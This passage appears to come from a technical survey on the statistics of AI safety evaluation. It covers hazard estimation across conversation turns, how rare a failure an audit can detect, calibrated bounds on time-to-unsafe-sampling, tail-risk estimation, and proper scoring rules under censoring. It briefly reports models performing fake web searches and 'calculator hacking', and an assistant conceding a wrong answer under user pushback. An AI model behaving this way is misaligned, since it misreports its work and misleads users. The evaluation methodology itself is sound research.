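| Turns | Turns at risk | Failures | Raw rate | Prior worth 200 turns | Prior worth 2,000 turns | Prior worth 20,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.10% | 0.100% | 0.100% | 0.100% |
| 6–10 | 3,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.006% | 0.040% | 0.087% |
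| 11–20 | 500 | 2 | 0.40% | 0.314% | 0.160% | 0.107% |

The choice of m, the number of turns the prior is worth, hardly affects the forecast for the first group, because that group's observed failure rate matches the prior mean. For turns 6–10, it changes the forecast by a factor of 14. That group had no observed failures, so when m is 2,000, the numerator consists entirely of the prior's two imaginary failures.

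A hierarchical model estimates m from how much the groups differ beyond what chance would produce, but twelve failures are too few for this to work well. Even if the hazard were 0.1% at every turn, the last group would have two or more failures 9% of the time, so the apparent rise after turn 10 may be noise. It is more honest to report the forecast for several values of m.

Pooling across failure types requires more care, because their rates differ widely. Williams and colleagues measured rates for nine kinds of disallowed content in GPT-5.4's production traffic, which ranged from 3.7 per 100,000 replies for self-harm to 110.2 for sexual content. Pulling every rate towards a common average would badly overstate the one for self-harm. The same type's rate in the previous model is a better starting point, but the prior must allow for large changes. The rate for extremist content, for example,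 was 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 in four successive models.

### How rare a failure an audit can find

Discovering an unknown failure is a different problem from estimating the rate of a known one. Before examining GPT-5.4's production data, Williams and colleagues preregistered a calculation of how common a new type of misbehaviour would have to be for their audit to find it reliably. They assumed that the audit would notice any type that occurred at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new types. They accepted a 5% chance of missing at least one, which allows a 0.5% chance of missing each type.

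The detectable rate θ is the smallest one that satisfies

P[Binomial(N, θ) < 10] ≤ 0.005,

where N, the number of sampled items, was about 700,000. Expecting ten occurrences isn't enough, because the actual count will often be lower:

| Rate per 100,000 | Expected occurrences in 700,000 | Chance of fewer than ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 10 | 46% |
| 2.14 | 15 | 7% |
| 2.86 | 20 | 0.5% |

The smallest reliably detectable rate is therefore about 2.86 in 100,000. Under the same rules, detecting a failure that occurs once in a million replies would take about 20 million samples. Sheahan and Carroll's sample of 100,000 was enough to detect a similar minimum rate, 3 in 100,000, only because they required just a 95% chance of seeing the failure once.

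The assumption that the audit never misses a type with ten occurrences is much less certain than the binomial calculation. If the audit recognised only half of all occurrences and needed to recognise ten, the detectable rate would double to 5.7 in 100,000. If it missed one type in ten no matter how often the type occurred, the chance of a miss would be at least 10% whatever the sample size.

The evidence for the audit's sensitivity is a single retrospective case, in which it would have caught calculator hacking, the fake web searches mentioned earlier, before GPT-5.1's release. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence from a relatively common behaviour. At GPT-5.4's rate of 35.2 per 100,000, calculator hacking would appear about 250 times in 700,000 replies, so it is far easier to find than a behaviour that appears ten times.

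### Predicting how many samples it takes to see a failure

Testers can estimate how many replies to a prompt they would have to sample to get an unsafe one, instead of estimating the rate of unsafe replies. If each reply has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsafe, they would need 10,000 samples on average, but the first unsafe reply could easily come much sooner. There is a 90% chance that it won't come before sample 1,054, so 1,054 is a lower predictive bound at the 90% level.

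The difficulty is that nobody knows the probability for a new prompt, and sampling thousands of replies to every prompt is expensive. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, treat this as a survival problem in which the testers themselves decide when to stop observing. Their method works as follows:

1. For each training prompt, sample up to a fixed number of replies (500 in the experiments) and record when the first unsafe one appeared. If none did, the count is censored.
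2. Train a quantile model on these records. For any prompt x and level τ, it estimates the count q(x, τ) that the first unsafe reply has a probability τ of falling below.
3. Take a separate set of calibration prompts and set a sampling limit for each, such as its estimated 20% quantile, capped at some maximum. A random draw then determines whether to sample up to the limit or skip the prompt. The probability of sampling, π, depends on the prompt and the budget.
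4. For each candidate τ, estimate how often an unsafe reply comes before q(x, τ), giving each sampled prompt a weight of 1/π to make up for similar prompts that were skipped.
5. Use the largest τ for which this estimate, and the estimate for every smaller τ, is at most 10%.

A new prompt then needs only one run of the quantile model and no sampled replies.

The weights are essential because omitting them can make the miss rate look much lower than it is. For example, suppose 500 calibration prompts have a limit of 20 samples and another 500 have a limit of 2,000. Testers draw replies for all of the first group but only 50 prompts in the second. An unsafe reply comes before the candidate bound for 20 prompts in the first group and 7 of the 50 in the second. The unweighted miss rate is 27/550, or 4.9%, well below 10%. But each of the 50 prompts represents ten, so the weighted rate is (20 +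 70)/1,000, or 9%, just below 10%.

Davidov and colleagues choose the probabilities π to minimise the average weight for the expected number of samples the tester's budget allows, because large weights make the estimate noisy. The resulting π is proportional to one over the square root of the limit, up to a maximum of 1. A prompt with a limit 100 times as high is sampled a tenth as often, as in the example. The whole calibration then takes at most 110,000 samples on average instead of about a million.

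Simulations with 100,000 artificial prompts measured coverage, the share of cases in which the bound holds, against a target of 90%. The optimised method's coverage was close to 90% at every budget and varied least between runs. The uncalibrated quantile model fell short of the target. A simpler scheme, which set sampling limits without using the prompt, had coverage far below the target at small budgets and above it at large ones.

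The main test on real text used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 99,442 sentences. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, generated about 30 million replies by completing the first half of each sentence. An automatic classifier then labelled each reply as toxic or not. Coverage was again near 90% at all budgets. The uncalibrated model was too cautious this time, so its errors can go in either direction. Larger budgets let the optimised method give higher, more informative bounds, which exceeded the uncalibrated ones.

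The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. With probability 1 − δ, coverage is at least

90% − √[(2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ)/n],

where n is the number of calibration prompts and γ is the largest possible weight. For about 20,000 calibration prompts, as in the toxicity test, and δ = 5%, the guaranteed coverage is about 87% if no weight exceeds 1, and 72% if weights can reach 10. The experiments are better evidence of how the method performs, but they cover one small model and one classifier.

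The guarantee also applies only on average across prompts. In the example with 1,000 prompts, the bound fails for 4% of those with low limits and 14% of those with high ones. If a developer stopped monitoring the prompts with the highest bounds because they looked safest, those would be the prompts for which the bound is least reliable. Davidov and colleagues warn against this kind of selection. They assume that new prompts come from the same population as the calibration prompts.

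### Repeated samples are not successive turns

A bound of 1,054 samples applies to repeated replies to the same prefix, so it doesn't mean that a conversation will last 1,054 turns without a failure. Each turn of a conversation adds a reply and a new user message to the prefix, which can change the risk. In the conversation about whether 91 is prime, the assistant might give a wrong answer once in 10,000 samples at turn 1 and once in 10 at turn 6, after the user has claimed to teach mathematics.

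Sampling many replies to the prefix at turn 6 estimates the hazard for that prefix. To get a survival probability for the whole conversation, a tester would have to do this at every turn and also model what users write next. It is simpler to run whole conversations and count the turns until the first failure. The calibration method allows this because it doesn't require successive replies to be independent, but each run must be a complete conversation of the kind the forecast covers.

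Davidov and colleagues fix each sampling limit before seeing any replies, but in a conversation, testers may want to continue the runs that look most informative and stop the rest. In 2026, Feldman and Romano addressed multi-turn testing with Dynamic Allocation via PRojected Optimization (DAPRO), which divides the budget dynamically.

Testers can let the conversation so far influence whether they continue it, as long as they decide at random, with a known, non-zero probability of continuing. They can then weight the conversations that continue, using the same method as when users leave. Because the testers set the probabilities themselves, they don't have to guess why a conversation ended.

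Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, go a step further and update the bounds as tasks arrive. Their method, PROBE, gives an upper bound on the number of interactions an AI agent needs to complete a task. If the agent takes longer than the bound, the next bounds become more cautious, and if it finishes in time, they become slightly less so. When testers observe only a quarter of tasks, each observed miss has to count as four, which makes the updates erratic. PROBE steadies them with a model's estimate of the chance of a miss:

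| Result | Value used, if the estimated chance of a miss is 10% |
|---|---|
| Not observed | 0.1 |
| Observed, bound held | −0.3 |
| Observed, bound missed | 3.7 |

These values average out to the true miss rate even if the model's estimate of 10% is wrong, though a better estimate makes them less noisy. For example, if the true rate is 20%, the average is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × (0.2 × 3.7 − 0.8 × 0.3), which is 0.2.

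In experiments on software engineering, document retrieval and instruction following, PROBE's coverage was close to the 90% target. A simpler calibrated method was too cautious and gave looser bounds. Maor Lotan and colleagues suggest applying the approach to unsafe behaviour, but these experiments measured time to success. Safety failures may be harder to handle, because they can be much rarer than successes and none may appear within a small budget.

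### Rare replies and rare prompts

A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 could mean that every prompt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad reply, or that one prompt in 100,000 produces a bad reply every time. Sampling one reply per prompt can't distinguish these cases. Importance sampling helps estimate how often a known prompt gets a rare bad reply, and extrapolating from the riskiest tested prompts helps estimate the failure rate on untested ones.

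Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling. They draw replies from a modified version of the model, called the proposal, that produces harmful replies more often. They then weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal:

estimated risk = average of [p(reply)/q(reply) × harmful],

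where p is the original model's probability, q is the proposal's, and "harmful" is 1 or 0.

Suppose every harmful reply is 1,000 times more likely under the proposal than under the original model, which raises the total probability of a harmful reply from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. Among 500 samples from the proposal, about 50 will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.001, so the estimate for the original model is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, the chance of finding at least one harmful reply would be only about 5%.

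In this ideal case, importance sampling needs about a thousand times fewer samples for the same precision. In practice, the weights vary greatly from one reply to another, and Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They compared those estimates with 10,000 direct samples, but this check is not very precise, because a direct test of that size finds no failures 37% of the time when the true rate is 1 in 10,000.

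The method needs the probabilities that both models assign to each reply, which outsiders usually can't get for commercial models. The proposal must also be able to produce every kind of harmful reply that the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this formally by mixing some of the original model into the proposal, but a small sample can still miss some kinds. If half of the risk comes from a kind of reply that the proposal almost never produces, 500 samples will probably not include it. The estimate will then be about half the true value, and nothing in the sample will show the error.

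Their direct sampling also shows that testing one reply per prompt can miss many prompts that sometimes draw a harmful reply. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when each was asked once, but to 74.0% at least once when each was asked 10,000 times. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Grader errors could inflate the results of such repeated sampling, since a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce at least one false flag on 63% of prompts. Olmo's 17.9% implies a false-positive rate of no more than about 2 in 100,000 on its replies, but the rate could be higher on Llama's.

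Rewording a request, even without trying to get around the safeguards, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to similar prompts.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the risk from prompts outside the test set. They estimate the probability of a bad reply for each of, say, 1,000 prompts and look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for large n

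−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k).

This is a straight line on suitable logarithmic scales, and they fit it to the ten riskiest prompts and extend it. In an invented example, the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) and the riskiest in 1,000 has 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent shrinks in size by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of prompts grows tenfold. Continuing that pattern gives 2.67 and 1.78, which are probabilities of 0.2% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000. If the second measurement had been 1 in 32,000, the forecast for the riskiest prompt in 100,000 would have been 0.3%.

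Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, comparing it with a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the prompts. An error of 1 in this table means that a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten:

| Forecast | Average error, extrapolation from extremes | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk of any prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
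| Share of prompts above a risk threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one bad reply, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The extrapolation is clearly better, but its average error of 1.7 still corresponds to a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of forecasts of the highest risk were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The extrapolation underestimated the highest risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal, which is an advantage if the main concern is a false sense of security.

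These forecasts assume that test prompts and future prompts come from the same population, that the ten riskiest test prompts already follow the straight line, and that the line continues. The experiments tested whether the line continues for at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. A prompt from an untested kind of use, or one that a user has adapted after earlier refusals, may not fit the line. Importance sampling doesn't need these assumptions to estimate the risk of a known prompt, but it can't predict which prompts will arrive. The two methods can be combined by extrapolating from probabilities estimated with importance sampling. Angell and colleagues tried a combination of this kind and found that it could predict both average and worst-case risk on held-out prompts.

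## Scoring the forecasts

To judge a forecaster, evaluators give each forecast a penalty that depends on the outcome, then average the penalties over many forecasts.

Some obvious penalties encourage dishonest forecasts. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for a failure and 0 for an acceptable reply. If the true hazard is 10%, an honest forecast of 10% has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18. A forecast of zero has an expected penalty of 0.10, so the forecaster does best by giving zero.

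A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected penalty. Evaluators need a strictly proper rule because a rule can be proper and still be useless. Zobolas and colleagues give the example of a rule that assigns every forecast a penalty of 42.

### Two scores for a single turn

Let p be the forecast probability of failure, and let y be 1 if the reply fails and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is (p − y)². The logarithmic score is −log p if the reply fails and −log(1 − p) if it doesn't, using natural logarithms. Lower scores are better for both.

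If the true hazard is h, the expected Brier score is

h(1 − p)² + (1 − h)p² = (p − h)² + h(1 − h).

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when p = h, so the score is strictly proper. The expected log score is

−h log p − (1 − h) log(1 − p).

Its derivative with respect to p is −h/p + (1 − h)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = h. The second derivative is positive everywhere, so this is the minimum.

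Even a perfect forecaster gets a penalty, because outcomes are uncertain. At a hazard of 10%, the best possible expected Brier score is 0.09.

### Adding up the turns

The score for a conversation is the sum of the scores for the turns at which it was at risk. Suppose the forecasts for turns 1 to 3 are 2%, 2% and 4%. If the conversation ends safely after turn 3, its log score is

−log 0.98 − log 0.98 − log 0.96 = 0.081.

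If it fails at turn 3, the last term becomes −log 0.04, and the total is 3.259.

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so the first total is −log S(3) and the second is −log[S(2) × h(3)]. S(3) and S(2) × h(3) are the factors that the two conversations contributed to the likelihood in the life-table calculation, so the summed log score is the censored log-likelihood with its sign reversed. Fitting by maximum likelihood therefore selects the model with the best log score on the training data.

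The sum is also proper, because its expected value is a weighted sum of the expected scores at each turn, and each of those is lowest when the forecast equals the true hazard. The weight on each turn is the chance that a conversation is at risk at that turn. The same is true of Brier scores summed over the turns at risk. Neither sum requires an assumption about why users leave, as long as the forecaster is predicting the hazard among conversations that reach each turn. Both do require that the forecasts don't affect which turns take place. A monitor that blocks a reply whenever the forecast is high breaks this condition, because nobody can score the blocked reply.

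Turns after a conversation ends have no outcome, so they get no score. Counting them as safe would reward forecasts that are far too low. In the life table of 1,000 conversations, 100 were at risk at turn 4 and 8 of them failed, a hazard of 8%. Another 860 had ended earlier without a failure. Counting those 860 as safe at turn 4 would make the best-scoring forecast 8/960, or 0.8%, a tenth of the correct figure.

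### Weighting by turn or by conversation

Adding up the scores from every turn gives long conversations more influence. Dividing each conversation's total by the number of turns scored would make conversations count equally, but it makes the score improper, because a failure shortens the record and so changes the divisor.

Take a test of two turns with a true hazard of 10% at each. A conversation that fails at turn 1 has only one scored turn, which gets a weight of 1. A conversation that passes turn 1 has two scored turns, which get a weight of ½ each. The best-scoring forecast for turn 1 is then

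0.1 × 1/(0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × ½) = 18%,

almost twice the truth.

Averaging the total scores of the conversations, without first dividing each total by its number of turns, avoids this. On a given set of conversations, this method ranks forecasters in the same order as averaging over all turns, since both divide the same sum, one by the number of conversations and the other by the number of turns.

Weights are safe if they depend only on what is known before the reply, such as the turn number, but they change which errors matter most. In the life table, turn 1 accounts for 54% of all scored turns and turn 4 for 5%, so without weights a forecaster can score well overall despite poor forecasts for turn 4. Giving each turn number the same total weight corrects this, but a quarter of the score then depends on the 100 conversations that reached turn 4, with eight failures among them. This makes the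 score noisier, which a developer who mainly worries about long conversations may accept.

### Rare failures and forecasts of zero

Suppose the true hazard is 1 in 1,000. The table shows how much two wrong forecasts add to the expected penalty:

| Forecast | Added Brier penalty | Added log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00000081 | 0.0014 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |

When the true chance of failure at a turn is about 0.001, the best possible expected Brier score is also about 0.001. A forecast ten times too low adds less than a millionth to that score, making it only 0.08% worse, but it makes the expected log score 18% worse. The Brier score also penalises a forecast ten times too high a hundred times as much as one ten times too low, while for the log score the ratio is about five. Someone who fears underestimating a rare failure should therefore prefer the log score.

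The Brier score's penalties are tiny here, but it can still distinguish the forecasts with enough turns because its random variation is also tiny. An evaluator needs roughly 19,000 turns with the Brier score, or 10,000 with the log score, for the expected difference in score between the true hazard and the forecast of 1 in 10,000 to be about twice its standard error. However, reporting Brier scores to three decimal places would hide the difference.

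The two scores differ most on forecasts of zero. If the forecast is zero and the reply fails, the Brier penalty is 1, hardly more than the 0.9998 for a forecast of 1 in 10,000. The log penalty is infinite, and no number of good forecasts can offset it. That penalty is reasonable for a forecaster who has judged failure impossible, but a life table gives a forecast of zero at every turn where the data happen to contain no failures.

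Some evaluators avoid infinite scores by replacing forecasts of zero with a small number, which then determines the penalty if a failure occurs. The penalty is 13.8 if the number is one in a million and 34.5 if it is 10⁻¹⁵. It is better for the forecaster to submit a positive probability, using a prior as in the previous section.

### What to compare a score with

A forecaster who always gives zero has a Brier score of 0.001 when the hazard is 1 in 1,000. That sounds excellent, but it is slightly worse than the score for giving everyone 0.1%. A score needs a baseline, and the usual comparison is the skill score:

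skill = 1 − (forecaster's score/baseline's score).

A skill of zero means no improvement on the baseline, and a negative skill means the baseline was better. A baseline that always forecasts 50% is too easy to beat. A constant hazard is fairer, and a separate hazard for each turn is fairer still. A model that reads the prefix should have to beat the per-turn baseline, since otherwise it may only have learned that risk changes with the turn number. Both hazard baselines must be estimated from earlier conversations, because estimates from the test conversations would use the outcomes being forecast.

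A useful forecast can have a low skill score. In the first section's example, half of the conversations at turn 6 had a hazard of 18% and half had 2%, so the average was 10%. A forecaster who gives each conversation its true hazard has an expected Brier score of 0.0836, and one who gives every conversation 10% has 0.0900. The first forecaster's skill is only 7% (12% with the log score), even though the two groups' risks differ by a factor of nine.

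### Scoring a whole survival curve

The forecasts so far each cover one turn, but a developer may want to score a forecast made at the start that covers several, such as an 85% chance of no failure through turn 4. If a conversation ended without a failure before turn 4, we don't know whether it would have failed by then. The usual solution is to leave such conversations out and give more weight to similar ones that remained, as with the weighted hazard.

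Let G(u) be the probability that observation would continue at least to turn u if there were no failure. The censoring-weighted Brier score for turn t is the average, over all conversations, of

- S(t)²/G(u) if the conversation failed at turn u, with u no later than t
- (1 − S(t))²/G(t) if it came through turn t without a failure
- 0 if it ended earlier without a failure.

In the life table, 500 of the 980 conversations that had no failure through turn 1 continued, so G(2) is 0.51. The same calculation gives 0.26 for G(3) and 0.108 for G(4). Each of the 92 conversations that had no failure through turn 4 therefore has a weight of 9.2, and their weights add up to 848. The weights of the 48 failures, most of which are smaller, add up to 152. The best-scoring single forecast is 84.8%, which is the Kaplan-Meier estimate. Without weights, it would be 92/140, or 66%.

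The ranked probability score covers the whole curve by adding up the Brier scores for every turn. Write F(t) for 1 − S(t), the forecast chance of a failure by turn t. Jonkers and colleagues derive a censored version for continuous time, which for turns becomes

- F(1)² + … + F(c)² for a conversation that ended safely after turn c
- F(1)² + … + F(u − 1)², plus the sum over t from u onwards of [G(t)/G(u)] × (1 − F(t))², for one that failed at turn u.

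The ratio G(t)/G(u) is the chance that a conversation observed at turn u would also have been observed at turn t. A failure at turn 1 counts for 0.108 in the score at turn 4, because only about 11% of conversations would still have been running by then. If failures counted fully at every later turn, they would outweigh the conversations that have not failed, which stop counting when they end.

An earlier score, the survival-CRPS, has this flaw. Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* that it isn't proper, although its inventors had argued that it was. If every test stops at the same time, the best-scoring forecast is certain failure by that time, whatever the true rate. In their simulated example with random stopping times, the true distribution scored 3.884 and a false one scored 1.646, where lower is better.

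### The dispute over which scores are proper

Rindt and colleagues proved that the censored log score is proper if, given the features, the time of leaving is unrelated to the time of failure. Their proof covers any pattern of leaving, including a fixed stopping time. They also showed that the weighted Brier score can be improper when leaving depends on the features but the weights don't. In one simulation, the true distribution got a worse score (0.220) than a false one (0.204).

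The earlier example of hard and easy questions has the same problem. Users with hard questions left more often, and the assistant would have failed more often with them had they stayed. If an evaluator gave all remaining conversations the same weight, the best-scoring forecast of a failure within two turns would be 4.0%, though the true figure was 5.9%. Separate weights for hard and easy questions would fix this. In practice, to compare models of failure, the evaluator must choose a model of when users leave, and the ranking may depend on that choice.

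Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, objected that the proof for the log score assumes very fine time intervals. If a patient leaves halfway through a one-year interval, the score has to account for a possible failure in the other half. The objection is fair for patients but doesn't apply to turns, because a conversation that ends after turn 3 has completed turn 3, so no part of an interval is missing.

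Zobolas and colleagues, in a revision of work led by Sonabend, make the stronger claim that the weighted Brier and log scores can become improper when some subjects never fail or leave. They agree that both scores are strictly proper when every subject eventually does one or the other, but they apply their claim to studies that end before everyone has failed. According to their formula, the Brier score then favours survival forecasts that are too low.

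This claim appears to come from an omission in the calculation, which integrates the score over all finite times and so leaves out subjects who never fail and never leave. Real tests record these subjects as survivors. The share of conversations observed to survive turn t is S(t) × G(t), and dividing by G(t) gives S(t) without bias. Including these subjects also corrects the log score.

Their simulations seem to support the claim, but the result probably comes from scoring at the boundary of the observation period, not from the score itself. When they ended observation at a fixed time, by which 80% of subjects would have failed, the Brier score at a late evaluation time still favoured wrong forecasts in 6.35% of simulations with 10,000 observations each. The late time in their main design was the 90th percentile of the observed times. If more than 10% of subjects last until the cut-off, that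 percentile is the cut-off itself. The formula counts subjects as survivors only if their recorded time is later than the evaluation time, so in that case it would count none.

Their other simulations are more useful. The log score never significantly favoured the wrong forecasts at any sample size they tried. The late Brier score did so in 12.1% of simulations with 10 observations, 3.2% with 100 and none with 10,000. They recommend test sets of at least 50 to 100 observations, but failures were common in these simulations. At a hazard of 0.1%, 100 short conversations would probably contain no failures.

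The log score summed over turns at risk is the safest choice for turn-by-turn forecasts. The weighted Brier score is useful for a forecast at a single horizon if the evaluator can defend the weights.

### Weights that come from the forecast

Yanagisawa proposed Brier and ranked probability scores that keep the conversations with unknown outcomes and count each one as partly failed. If a conversation ended cleanly after turn c, the fraction counted as failed by a later turn t is

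w = (F(t) − F(c))/(1 − F(c)).

Yanagisawa proved that these scores are proper if w comes from the true distribution. Nobody knows it, so a model in training calculates w from its current forecast. Yanagisawa accepts this for training but says that, of the scores he extends, only the simple log score is suitable for evaluation.

Jonkers and colleagues tested what happens if evaluators calculate w from each forecast anyway. In their most extreme simulation, half of all failures came at about time 10 and half at about time 20. Observation stopped just before time 10 for 60% of cases. They compared the true forecast with four false ones that put no more than 5% of failures at time 10 and almost all the rest at time 20.

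The result is easy to reproduce for a moment between the two times, when the true chance of having failed is 50%. The true forecast has a penalty of 0.25 in every case. A forecast near zero has a penalty of about 1 for the 20% of cases that visibly fail and almost none for the 20% that visibly survive. For the other 60%, the evaluator fills in the missing outcome from the forecast itself, which implies that almost none have failed, so their penalty is also almost zero. The average penalty is about 0.20, which is better than the true forecast's 0.25. If w came from the true distribution, half of the missing cases would count as failures and the average would be about 0.50.

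In the full simulation, the true forecast came last of the five on the ranked probability score, with 6.25 against 4.60 for the best false forecast. It also came last on both versions of the Brier score. That simulation was designed to expose the flaw, but the true forecast came only second on the ranked probability score in two of the three more ordinary simulations.

Scoring every forecaster with the same weights, based on when observation stops, ranked the true forecast first in all four simulations. The weights must still be roughly right. When Jonkers and colleagues deliberately used a model of when observation stops that ignored the features, one Brier score ranked a nearly true forecast slightly ahead of the true one (0.1273 against 0.1279).

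### Turns that nobody observed

No score can test a forecast for turns beyond the end of the data. Two forecasters who agreed on turns 1 to 4 of the life table but disagreed completely about turn 10 would get the same result on every score based on those logs. Jonkers and colleagues give the example of a five-year risk, which cannot be tested in a study with two years of follow-up.

A score at a given turn covers only the kinds of conversation that reached that turn. If no conversation about medication lasts beyond turn 3, a good overall score at turn 6 is no evidence that the forecasts are accurate for medication conversations at turn 6. For each kind of conversation, evaluators should state the last turn scored and how many conversations reached it.

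### What the concordance index misses

Many studies of survival models rely on the C-index, which measures only how well a model ranks conversations by risk. A good ranking helps a team that can review only 100 conversations choose the riskiest ones. But the C-index doesn't measure whether the probabilities are accurate. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that doubling every predicted failure time would leave a model's C-index unchanged. A forecaster who gave hazards of 10% and 20% when the true hazards were 1% and 2% would also rank the conversations perfectly.

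Lillelund and colleagues reviewed 92 survival-analysis papers from 2023 to 2025 and judged that about 72% used measures that didn't fit their stated aims, often without justifying their assumptions about censoring. The C-index was the most common measure.

A variant called time-dependent concordance compares predicted survival probabilities at the moment of each failure. It can score false curves higher than true ones. At each moment, the score is highest when the group with the greater current hazard has the lower predicted survival. True survival also depends on earlier hazards, so a group whose hazard was low until now may have both the higher survival probability and the higher current hazard. Rindt and colleagues used this to construct false curves that scored 0.749, compared with 0.541 for the true ones.

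### A published table that looks too good

In the eight-round pushback test by Li and colleagues, the C-index hardly separated the models. Their Brier scores, averaged over the rounds, were much further apart, at 0.344 for the basic Cox model and 0.180 for the Weibull accelerated failure time model. Li and colleagues concluded that the accelerated failure time models were far better calibrated, especially in late rounds. These are some of their scores by round:

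| Model | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 6 | Round 7 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.123 | 0.366 | 0.432 | 0.446 | 0.446 |
| Weibull | 0.123 | 0.267 | 0.195 | 0.120 | 0.027 |
| Log-normal | 0.122 | 0.265 | 0.209 | 0.116 | 0.000 |
| Random survival forest | 0.122 | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.084 |

The scores of 0.027 and 0.000 at round 8 are suspicious. In the test of the alert system, 52 of 140 conversations (37%) had not failed by that round. If the same share applied here, giving every conversation a 37% chance of survival would score 0.23. To get a score that rounds to 0.000, the forecasts must be almost certain about which conversations fail and almost never wrong.

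The 140 conversations must be only part of the test set. The data contain 36,951 turns with at most nine per conversation, so there were at least 4,100 conversations. The fifth held out for testing must therefore have had more than 800. The share of survivors among those is unknown, but it was probably substantial, because Li and colleagues report that the median low-risk conversation lasted until about the end of the test.

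*The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (Kvamme and Borgan, 2019) describes an error that could produce such scores. When every conversation's stopping time is fixed and known, an evaluator may set G to 1 before that time and 0 from then on. A conversation that survives all eight rounds has a recorded time of 8, so at round 8 it counts neither as a failure nor as lasting beyond round 8, and it drops out of the score. Only the failures remain, each with a penalty of S(8)², so the best-scoring forecast is that nothing survives. With 88 failures and 52 survivors, that forecast would score 0, instead of the 0.37 it would score if the survivors counted.

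The log-normal model's other scores make it hard to believe that survivors counted in the scoring. To score 0.000 at round 8, the model would have had to give survivors almost a 100% chance of lasting through that round. Because a survival curve can't rise, it would also have correctly given them almost a 100% chance of lasting through round 4. All the error at round 4 would then come from conversations that failed at some point. If those were 63% of the total, their average Brier score at round 4 would be 0.265/0.63, or 0.42, while forecasting 50% for each would score 0.25. The model would have predicted almost perfectly which conversations would fail by round 8, but done much worse than a constant 50% forecast at predicting which of those would fail by round 4.

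The scores had been falling since round 4, so dropping survivors only at round 8 doesn't explain the whole table. At round 7, survivors' recorded time of 8 is still late enough for them to count. The pattern would make sense if the evaluation left survivors out of every round. If all the remaining conversations fail by round 8, a forecaster who knows only the share that has failed so far, F, scores F(1 − F). This score rises to 0.25 when half have failed and returns to zero at round 8, much like the scores of the accelerated failure time models. Those models also used features of the whole conversation, which may have helped them in late rounds.

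The most likely explanation is therefore that the score left out survivors, perhaps in all rounds. This is an inference from the published numbers, since Li and colleagues don't describe how they handled conversations without a failure. It only partly explains the Cox scores. A score of 0.446 is far worse than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. If only failures were scored, it corresponds to a typical survival forecast of about 67% at round 8, which is high when perhaps 37% of conversations survived. But leaving out survivors would exaggerate the penalty for high survival forecasts and reward low ones, so the table isn't good evidence that the accelerated failure time models were better calibrated.

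Kvamme and Borgan found a similar reversal in data from KKBox, a music streaming service, where the event was a customer cancelling. They compared a survival model with a classifier that discarded customers whose outcome was unknown, which biases the classifier towards predicting cancellation. On 100,000 test customers, the biased classifier scored better than the survival model at late times on the usual weighted Brier score.

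Their solution, the administrative Brier score, includes a subject at time t only if that subject's planned stopping time is t or later, whether or not the subject has already failed. With these scores, the survival model did better. If a developer ran half of its tests for five turns and half for ten, the score at turn 8 would use only the ten-turn tests. It would leave out even the failures from the five-turn tests, because the survivors of those tests can't be scored at turn 8.

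Li and colleagues' test has the same limit for every conversation, so it doesn't need weights or exclusions. Recalculating the table would only require counting every conversation in every round and treating those still correct after round 8 as survivors.

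## Checking and repairing calibration

A Brier score mixes two kinds of error that need different remedies. At turn 6 in the first section's example, half of the conversations had a hazard of 18% and half had 2%. Suppose one forecaster gives all of them 10%, while another can tell the groups apart but puts both eight points too high, at 26% and 10%. Both have an expected Brier score of 0.0900. Subtracting eight points from every forecast lowers the second forecaster's score to 0.0836. The first forecaster can't improve without learning something new about the conversations.

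### What the Brier score is made of

To separate the two errors, group the turns by forecast. For each group, let p be the forecast, q the observed share of failures and w the group's share of all turns. As with a single turn, the group's average score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Write r for the overall failure rate. Averaging over the groups and rearranging the last term, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) does in a short derivation, gives

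Brier score = sum of w(p − q)² − sum of w(q − r)² + r(1 − r).

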